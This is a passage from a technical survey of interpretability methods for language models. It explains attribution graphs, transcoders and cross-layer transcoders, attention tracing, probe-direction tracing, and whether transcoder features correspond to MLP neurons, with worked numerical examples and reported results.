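- **Feature nodes** stand for the active features, with a separate node for each token position where a feature is active.
- **Error nodes** stand for the differences added in step 4, one for each layer and position.
- **Output nodes** stand for the logits of candidate next tokens.

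An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σₙ (write direction of s for layer n) · Jₙ · (read direction of t)

The sum runs over the layers to which s writes before t reads. The matrix Jₙ collects all the linear routes from the output of layer n to the target. These routes run along the residual stream and through attention heads, with the attention weights held fixed. None passes through another MLP, so each edge is a direct effect, like Arora and colleagues' edges between neurons. For an output node, the token's unembedding vector replaces the read direction.

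Suppose a feature in layer 4 has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) to the MLP output of layer 4 and (0.5, 1) to that of layer 5. A feature at the same token position in layer 6 has the read direction (1, 1). If no attention head is involved, w is the sum of the dot products of the two write vectors with the read direction, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the edge is 2 × 2.5 = 5. If the target is at a later position, an attention head has to carry the information there. With an attention weight of 0.4 and a matrix that leaves these vectors unchanged, the edge through a head in layer 6 would be 0.4 × 5 = 2.

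Because everything between features is linear, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

pre-activation of t = Σₛ edge(s → t)

In the same-position case, if an embedding contributes 1 and the error nodes contribute −2, the pre-activation is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. When a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant to this sum. *DifFRACT* leaves such constants out of the graph.

### Pruning the graph

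Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of one node on another along a path is then the product of the edges on that path, and its total influence is the sum over all paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of total influences is

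B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output receives 4 from a feature and 1 directly from an embedding, so the rescaled edges are 0.8 and 0.2. The feature receives 3 from the same embedding and −1 from an error node, which become 0.75 and 0.25. The embedding's total influence on the output is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the error node's is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. But the 20% is calculated from the graph, not by ablation, so it doesn't measure circuit faithfulness. Pruning also uses absolute values, so two large edges that cancel each other both count as influential.

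Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from embeddings to output that passes through no error nodes. In the example above, it is 0.8. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from non-error nodes. Higher is better here, unlike for circuit completeness. On one prompt from a patent text, the 10-million-feature CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders of the same total size.

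Later improvements have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* chooses which features stay active by comparing them across layers. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with choosing within each layer.

### How a model writes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model could not have memorized its acronym. Even after pruning, graphs often have hundreds of nodes, so they combined features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, they grouped three features that were active on "Digital" and responded to the word in different cases and contexts, because only its first letter matters for the acronym and all three had positive edges to the same later features.

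The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the final token, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into features for larger parts of the answer, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to that logit through attention alone. Separate features detect that the model is writing an acronym that already begins with N.

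"National" has very little influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that the word matters mainly because it affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in one supernode and measured the others. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA_" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Reversing the sign of "say _A" had little effect on the output, but multiplying its activation by −5 did affect it. The "say _A" supernode has one feature, while "say D_" has six.

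### Comparing the graph with the original model

These experiments are a weak test of an attribution graph's direct edges and a stronger test of its indirect effects. The researchers hold the attention weights fixed and set the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers to values that include the change to the feature. A direct edge is the linear effect of one feature's write directions on another's read direction, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, but the effect on C depends on how the original model responds.

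Indirect effects often agree with the graph, but not always. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but changed the last digit to 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

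A broader check involved ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. The comparison used absolute values, so it shows that the graph predicts which effects are large but doesn't test whether it predicts their sign.

The most general test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their residual streams responded. One layer after the change, the responses pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over the following layers, especially in the magnitude of the response, and larger CLTs matched the magnitude less well than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the normalization divisors are partly responsible,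 because a frozen divisor can't grow with the residual stream.

A graph's short steps are therefore more reliable than its long ones. A claim that a layer-3 feature activated a layer-5 feature is more likely to be correct than a claim about a layer-3 feature's effect on layer 15. This matters particularly when tracing a feature back to the beginning of the model.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show how they were computed, which for many prompts is the most important step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction show where the name came from, but not why the heads attended to that token. Similarly, when the model chooses option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces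 the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

Error nodes leave another gap because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. They also have no labels. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware disguised by odd capitalization and scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features for refusal. CLTs are probably least accurate on unusual text like this, which is often what researchers most want to understand.

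The graph also omits inactive features, though suppressing a feature can be an important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognizing a famous name turns them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" reveals them, but a researcher would have to suspect that something is missing before making that comparison.

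### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both of them: the query position, which receives the information, and the key position, which supplies it. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

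score = Σᵢⱼ (activation of i) × (activation of j) × (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here i is a feature at the query position, j is a feature at the key position, the v's are their directions, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for the head. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the fixed product for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

Tracing features also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because two features may be many layers apart. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) possible routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so the edges through MLPs are gradients that may hold only for small changes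 on that prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method found two stages. At the first "Sally", heads attended to the title before the name and marked the name as an aunt's. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the important heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

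Knowing which heads carry an edge can be essential. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive much of their input from similar features at "banana", so the sources alone don't explain the difference. But different heads carry the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

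These explanations are partial. For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features, and that moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. They couldn't fully trace how the model computed the features because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The method also explains attention scores but not attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others had low scores.

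Other researchers replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which approximates an attention layer with many more heads that are simple and only active a few at a time on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, much like a transcoder feature. The research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to each Lorsa head's attention.

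Another approach is to simplify the model's attention first. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further, with a penalty on connections between tokens. The two models then used only 0.22% and 0.44% of the possible connections, with almost no increase in loss. This made it much easier to identify the heads behind each edge of a CLT graph. But the graph then describes the retrained model, which may not solve a task the way the original did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a method called ACC++ to find the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another. ACC++ uses a single forward pass and requires no retraining or replacement model.

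### Tracing a direction in the residual stream

The graphs described so far explain an output, but a model can represent a property without mentioning it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may predict that the platform "removed" the message. A graph for "removed" doesn't directly explain how the model recognized the message as toxic.

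Their method, concept-targeted attribution, traces a direction in the residual stream instead. They collected 5,000 texts with a property and 5,000 without it, and recorded the stream at the last token of each. The direction θ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. For a stream x, the probe score is

S = θ · x

This is the same dot product as the value of any residual stream feature, and θ can take the place of the target's read direction in the edge formula:

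edge(s → probe) = activation of s × Σₙ (write direction of s for layer n) · Jₙ · θ

The resulting graph shows which CLT features raised or lowered the score, and which earlier features activated those.

A probe can be accurate at a layer that only carries the property forward from earlier layers. Palit and colleagues therefore traced the score at the layer where its average on texts with the property rose most steeply, reasoning that the model was building the direction there. This choice may favour late layers, because the scores are not normalized and the residual stream usually grows in magnitude with depth.

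They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Reasoning" here means the difference between questions that need several steps and questions that need one fact. For 50 prompts per property, they built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. In Gemma, the average probe score and the share of prompts whose top next token changed were:

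| Property (layer) | Score before | Probe-only features ablated | Token-only features ablated | Shared features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% changed | 101.8, 100% changed | 36.5, 38% changed |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% changed | 28.7, 100% changed | 0.6, 30% changed |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% changed | −20.9, 92% changed | −11.2, 17% changed |
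| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% changed | 41.8, 100% changed | 2.9, 67% changed |

The first ablation is good evidence that the graphs find features that help produce the direction. For toxicity, removing about 190 features cut the score by 60% without changing the top token on any prompt. The reasoning result is harder to interpret because the score was negative on all the test prompts.

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a property and choosing the next token depend on separable circuits. The table supports only a weaker claim, because for every property except sentiment, ablating the shared features changed the probe score more than ablating the probe-only ones. The token-only result is also probably partly automatic, since the next-token graphs probably include many features from layers after the probe, which can't affect its score. For truthfulness in Llama, where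 the probe reads layer 1, the probe graph had about 23 features and the next-token graph about 371. A fairer comparison would use only features from layers before the probe and also ablate equal numbers of randomly chosen active features.

The results for Llama were weaker in other ways. Ablating the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, but that probe was only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing. For sentiment, the same ablation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero, although the researchers describe this as reducing its magnitude.

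The traces also help identify what a probe actually detects. The toxicity score depended heavily on two first-layer features that respond to insults and expletives, although it rose most steeply at layer 22. Several of the most informative features for truthfulness responded to place names or the style of news reports. The training data included many statements about cities, so the truthfulness direction may partly represent their subject and style rather than whether they are true.

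Feature labels remain a weak point. Palit and colleagues describe one first-layer feature, number 4345, as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity graphs. In the sentiment graphs, the same feature appeared on 87 of 100 prompts and was equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so there they describe it as representing the style of film reviews. The attribution may be correct in both cases, but at least one description must be incomplete.

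## Whether transcoder features match the MLP's own neurons

An attribution graph describes a transcoder that replaces the model's MLPs. The transcoder has learned to give nearly the same outputs as the MLPs, but it may compute them differently. If it does, even a perfect graph of the transcoder would misdescribe how the model computes them.

A toy problem in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows how this can happen. A network has to output the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose there are two coordinates, and the input (2, 1) is very common in the training data. A transcoder that copied the neurons would have two active features on this input, with activations of 2 and 1. Another transcoder could produce the same output with a single feature that reads and writes along (2, 1), with an activation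 of √5, about 2.24. Training penalizes total activation, so it favours the single feature, since 2.24 is less than the two features' total of 3. But on the input (2, 2), the single feature outputs (2.4, 1.2), while the network outputs (2, 2).

### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs made from transcoder features with graphs made from strongly active neurons, and noticed that many nodes seemed to be the same. A feature in one graph often had a counterpart in the other with similar top texts, promoted tokens and connections. To count such pairs, they compared weights. A gated neuron has two effective read directions, up + gate and up − gate, one for each sign of its activation, and a single write direction w. A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if, for one and the same neuron and ignoring signs,

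cosine(feature's read direction, up ± gate) > τ

cosine(feature's write direction, w) > τ

with τ set to 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, the best match between a random direction and a layer's 20,480 effective read directions would be about 0.08. But because 0.7² is 0.49, about half of the feature's squared length can still be orthogonal to the neuron's direction. The threshold is only partly arbitrary, because in most transcoders the neuron features form a visible cluster, separate from the rest, whose edge lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9.

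The researchers examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With τ at 0.7, neuron features made up these shares in seven of them:

| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
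| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

In seven of the 13 transcoders, neuron features account for more than half of all activations in the later layers. With the looser threshold of 0.6, the share is higher. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, it ranges from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Neuron features are a small part of the dictionary, but they account for this much of the activity because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size in the Gemma family, partly because larger models have more neurons to match while the dictionary size stays the same.

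A neuron feature only partly matches its neuron. The neuron's activation predicts when the feature is active with a median AUC of at least 0.977. But in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the layer's 32 strongest, so the feature seems to reflect only some of the neuron's uses.

### Jacobian agreement

Shabalin and Piotrowski next tested whether transcoders respond to changes in the input as the MLP does. An MLP's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In the absolute-value example, the network's Jacobian at (2, 1) has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the single feature's Jacobian has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). Treated as lists of four numbers, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the network and the feature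 give identical outputs at that input.

For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features:

J = Σᵢ (write direction of i) × (read direction of i)ᵀ

A researcher can therefore leave some features out of the sum and see how much agreement remains. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, but the other features together reached only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in six transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public collection, except that the other features matched the MLP somewhat better in the last few layers.

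The similarity of 0.3 is low partly because each active feature can respond to only one direction, so no transcoder with a few dozen active features could match the whole matrix. But when the researchers kept only the same number of the MLP's own strongest neurons, the similarity in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

Every neuron contributes its own term to the MLP's Jacobian, so a neuron feature, which has nearly the same read and write directions as a neuron, is almost certain to match part of the Jacobian. The low score of the other features is more informative, because a feature that summarized many neurons could also have matched the Jacobian, but these features mostly didn't.

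The test assumes that all directions of change matter equally. Real text moves the residual stream much more in some directions than in others, and a feature might be accurate for the common directions and wrong for the rest. The test also measures responses to tiny changes. An explanation like "this feature is active because of the surname" is a claim about what would happen if the surname were removed, which is a large change. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the transcoders predict the effects of changes that large.

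### Stability across training seeds

If a feature belongs to the model, a second transcoder should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of Top-k transcoders on the same layer that differed only in random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar read and write directions, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
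|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at each of these sizes. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary, 62% in the middle one and 48% in the largest. Going from 32,000 features to a million only slightly more than doubled the number that recurred, to 22,000. The researchers point out that this is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, though it may be a coincidence because about half of the 22,000 don't match any neuron.

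Recurring features also accounted for only 29.6% of activations in the smallest dictionary and 13.7% in the largest. A graph built with one of these transcoders would therefore consist mostly of features that a rerun would not reproduce.

The result is very different for JumpReLU transcoders. The one the researchers trained had 262,000 features. About 67,000 of them recurred but only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching one. The researchers do not explain what these features are. This is a serious exception because at least ten of the 13 public transcoders in their survey use JumpReLU. The claim that stable features are mostly neurons holds for the Top-k transcoders they trained, up to a certain size, but not for learned features in general.

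Failure to recur is also limited evidence against a feature. Suppose a model represents position in a line as a continuous quantity. One dictionary might have features that peak at characters 10, 20 and 30, and another at 15, 25 and 35. Few features would match across the two dictionaries, but both sets would describe something real. Conversely, two dictionaries trained on the same text could both contain a feature for a common phrase, as in the absolute-value example, even if the model has no such unit.

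### Drift from initialization

A feature's read direction is random at the start of training, and part of that initial direction can remain at the end. In two Top-k transcoders with 262,000 features, the median cosine similarity between the final and initial read directions was close to 0 for neuron features and 0.48 for the others, many of which were above 0.8. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these other features are somewhat arbitrary, which would also explain why they vary with the random seed. Neuron features are active more often and so get more training, but this did not fully explain the difference.

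A feature with a similarity of 0.48 to its starting direction has still moved far from it, since only 0.48², or 23%, of its squared length lies along that direction. Some of this remaining component may also be harmless. Ordinary gradient training adds multiples of the inputs to a read direction, so it has little effect along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and whatever remains there has little effect on when the feature is active. A better test would remove the remaining component and check whether the feature still responds to the same text.

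JumpReLU again gave a different result. When the researchers trained a JumpReLU transcoder from starting directions of the same length, most of the features that remained in use turned well away from their starting directions, whether or not the features matched a neuron.

A transcoder's initialization also affects how many neuron features it has after training. The researchers initialized one set of transcoders with read directions copied from the neurons, plus a little noise. After training, 92% of the features had read directions with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization. In one matched pair, the unexplained variance was 0.209 with neuron initialization and 0.195 with random initialization, so the two transcoders imitated the MLP about equally well. The training objective evidently doesn't determine whether a transcoder's features resemble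 the model's neurons. This weakens the case for reading the features as the model's own, but it also means a low count of neuron features may only reflect the training setup.

### Better reconstruction, worse prediction

A replacement for an MLP can be scored on reconstruction error or output prediction. Reconstruction error measures how far the replacement's output is from the MLP's, usually as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Output prediction measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the replacement runs in place of the MLP, usually as KL divergence. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons scored worse than transcoders on both.

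Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons and did nothing else. The FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and leaving out the weaker neurons probably upsets that step. They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

ŷ = W y + b

where y is the output of the neurons they kept. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their FVU was still substantially higher. The same happened in the other models they tested. Feeding the layer's input directly into the corrected output as well reduced the FVU further without improving the KL divergence.

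The scores can disagree because FVU counts every error by its size, while KL divergence counts only errors that affect the prediction. Suppose an MLP's output differs from its average by (10, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. A replacement that gives (10, 0) has an FVU of 1/101, or about 1%, but loses all the information the later layers use. One that gives (5, 1) has an FVU of 25/101, or about 25%, and leaves the prediction unchanged. The researchers infer that part of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction but does not affect the model's behaviour.

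The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because they get a correction trained partly to match the original model's output probabilities and the transcoders don't. A fair comparison would give both a correction of this kind. The corrected neurons are also not quite the model's own, because multiplying y by W replaces every neuron's write direction w with Ww. But their read directions and activations stay the same, so they are still much closer to the original than a dictionary trained from scratch.

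Low reconstruction error doesn't show that two networks have the same neurons, even when they share a design. In another experiment, the researchers trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP of the same width as the original explained 97.7% of the variance but matched only 72.6% of the original neurons. One with an eighth of the width still explained about 85% of the variance, but matched only 0.9% of the original neurons, out of a possible 12.5%.

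### What learned features add

Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders on the premise that interpretable features usually combine very many neurons. The translation of the Russian word for "red" is a small-scale example. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, one of the three neurons involved responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A Top-k transcoder had a feature whose top examples contained only "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated its write direction with four neurons:

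0.68 × ("red" or "transparent") + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (words like "rid" and "rig") + 0.09 × (the letter R)

The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The colour neuron distinguishes "red" from "transparent", so the combination has a clear meaning that no single neuron has.

This only partly supports the premise, since four neurons are not many. Other measurements suggest that small groups like this are common. When a feature in one of the Top-k transcoders was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 strongest 64% of the time, against about 1% by chance. But whether the "red" feature appears depends on the dictionary. On the same prompt, the graph from a Gemma Scope transcoder contained only neuron features for the three original neurons, one of which still mixed "red" with "transparent". The researchers are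 unsure how far the model actually represents the cleaner concepts.

Many transcoder features are most active on one specific word pair, while neurons in dense models almost never are. This difference is harder for defenders of neurons to dismiss. In earlier automated comparisons, learned features also had higher interpretability scores than neurons. Sorting tests show that much of this gap comes from the neurons' weaker activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say their findings explain the gap but do not eliminate it.

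Neuron features are also least common in the early layers. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most 33% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs, and often less than 20% after pruning. In the last third, they made up about 40% or more with nearly every transcoder. One possible reason is that early neurons are more polysemantic, so copying them is less useful for a transcoder. Because a trace that begins at the input tokens passes through the early layers first, learned features are most useful at the start of the trace and neurons are most useful near the end.

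### Line-position features

For some features, such as those for position in a line, the choice of unit makes little difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured tuning curves for these features in Gemma 3 4B, using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped into lines of 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, seven of the eight clean features followed a neuron's curve, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.98. Most of the seven were also neuron features by their weights. A researcher using either unit would find detectors that each cover a stretch of the line.

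The eighth feature shows why the weights are necessary. Its curve had a broad peak, and 462 neurons had curves that correlated with it above 0.7, but none had a matching read direction. Among thousands of neurons, it is easy to find one that varies with a single quantity in a similar way.

The match was also less complete outside this selection. Across all layers, 142 features passed a loose test for having a peak, but only 27 of them matched a neuron, concentrated in layers 18 to 26. From layer 18, the average residual stream traces a smooth spiral as the position increases, which suggests the model represents position as a continuous quantity. One neuron in layer 21 matched two transcoder features with slightly shifted peaks, so the number of "position features" in a graph partly reflects how finely the dictionary divides the range of positions.

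### Cross-layer connections that skip steps

The results so far mostly concern transcoders that imitate one layer at a time. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, have a further problem. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network took four inputs and checked whether the first two differed from each other and the last two did too. The first layer compared each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combined the results.

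A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole input combinations and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The real network can't produce the correct answer without its second-layer neuron, but the CLT's graph has no node for that neuron.

Lange and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on activity. In a common version, each feature's penalty scales with the combined length of all its write directions. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41. For two separate features that each write one such vector, the lengths add up to 2. Training therefore favors early features that also produce a later layer's output, whether or not the model computes the result in one step.

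It is less clear how much this affects real models. Replacing a network with a lookup table is easy when there are only 16 possible inputs, but would be far harder for ordinary text. The researchers found that a CLT for GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also looked at how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT had no equivalent features, and its graph made the answer look like pure memorization. The steering result favours the graph with the verb features, though nobody can be certain which graph is right without knowing the true mechanism.

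Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public CLTs. Features that wrote more of their output to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. Some correlation would arise even if the connections were faithful, because each neuron writes to only one layer, and a feature that correctly summarized a chain of neurons in several layers wouldn't closely match any one of them. To tell a harmless summary from a skipped step, a researcher has to stop the later layer from receiving the earlier layer's output in the original model. If the later layer was only strengthening what the earlier one wrote, much of the feature should survive.

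### Are neurons the right unit?

In October 2026, Cammarata made the broadest case for neurons in an informal essay, arguing that the field had abandoned them because it misinterpreted its main examples. Cammarata had helped find many of these examples in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The best-known is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

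In the essay's main experiment, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, the smaller networks should have started combining unrelated things in single neurons. Instead, their neurons were coarser, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that the original model's neurons were hard to interpret because its deep layers trained poorly.

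Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the two signs of each neuron as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the triggers came to share a neuron, but a researcher tracing a feature still needs to know which trigger was present. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

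Even if the 90% figure is right, it measures only how many neurons have a clear meaning, which leaves open how many of the model's concepts have their own neuron. The "red" example would be compatible with any percentage, because that concept had no neuron of its own and appeared only in a combination of neurons. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unknown how much such combinations matter.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take a more limited position. They recommend comparing any dictionary with the roughly 64 most active neurons in the layer, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also recommend avoiding transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, and a transcoder with 262,144 features, about one for each sign of each neuron, matched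 only 25.6% of the neurons. They still think transcoders are useful for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons.

Others doubt that a better unit would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped develop transcoders, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

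Hilton's and Cammarata's percentages don't directly conflict, because Hilton's depends on what counts as understanding and Cammarata's on what counts as one job. A researcher could describe nearly every neuron correctly and still be unable to explain a complex behaviour. Even for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues' graph had too many connections between neurons to read directly. Transcoder features can simplify such a graph by merging neurons that work together, but only if the model uses them as a group.

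## Criteria for confirming or refuting a proposed mechanism

A trace usually ends in the claim that a feature arises because certain units, either neurons or transcoder features, read one direction and write another. Such a claim implies several predictions, and tests may confirm some of them and refute others.

| Test | Prediction | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New texts and near misses | The neurons are active where the feature is present and inactive on near misses | The feature is strong while the neurons are inactive |
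| Attribution | Their contributions, plus what the stream already carried, add up to the feature's value | A large part of the value has no named source |
| Removal | The feature falls by about the size of their contribution | It doesn't fall, even with later layers held fixed |
| Insertion | The feature rises when the neurons take their activations from a text that has it | It doesn't rise |
| Random controls | Random directions of equal norm, or random sets of neurons, do much less | They do about as much |
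| Remainder | Little of the feature survives without the neurons | Most of it survives |
| Repetition | Another baseline, dataset or dictionary seed gives the same result | The result depends on one such choice |

In the earlier worked example, a feature had a value of 2.7, and neuron A contributed 1.8 of it. Setting A's activation to zero should lower the value to 0.9. On a text where A is normally inactive and the feature's value is 0.2, giving A the activation it had in the example should raise the value to 2.0. If both happen, A contributes to the feature as claimed. The stronger claim that A alone produces the feature still fails, because a third of the original value remains without A.

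These two results are almost guaranteed right after the layer, because the stream is a sum. The experiment becomes informative when the researcher measures a later effect, such as the feature's value three layers on or the word the model outputs.

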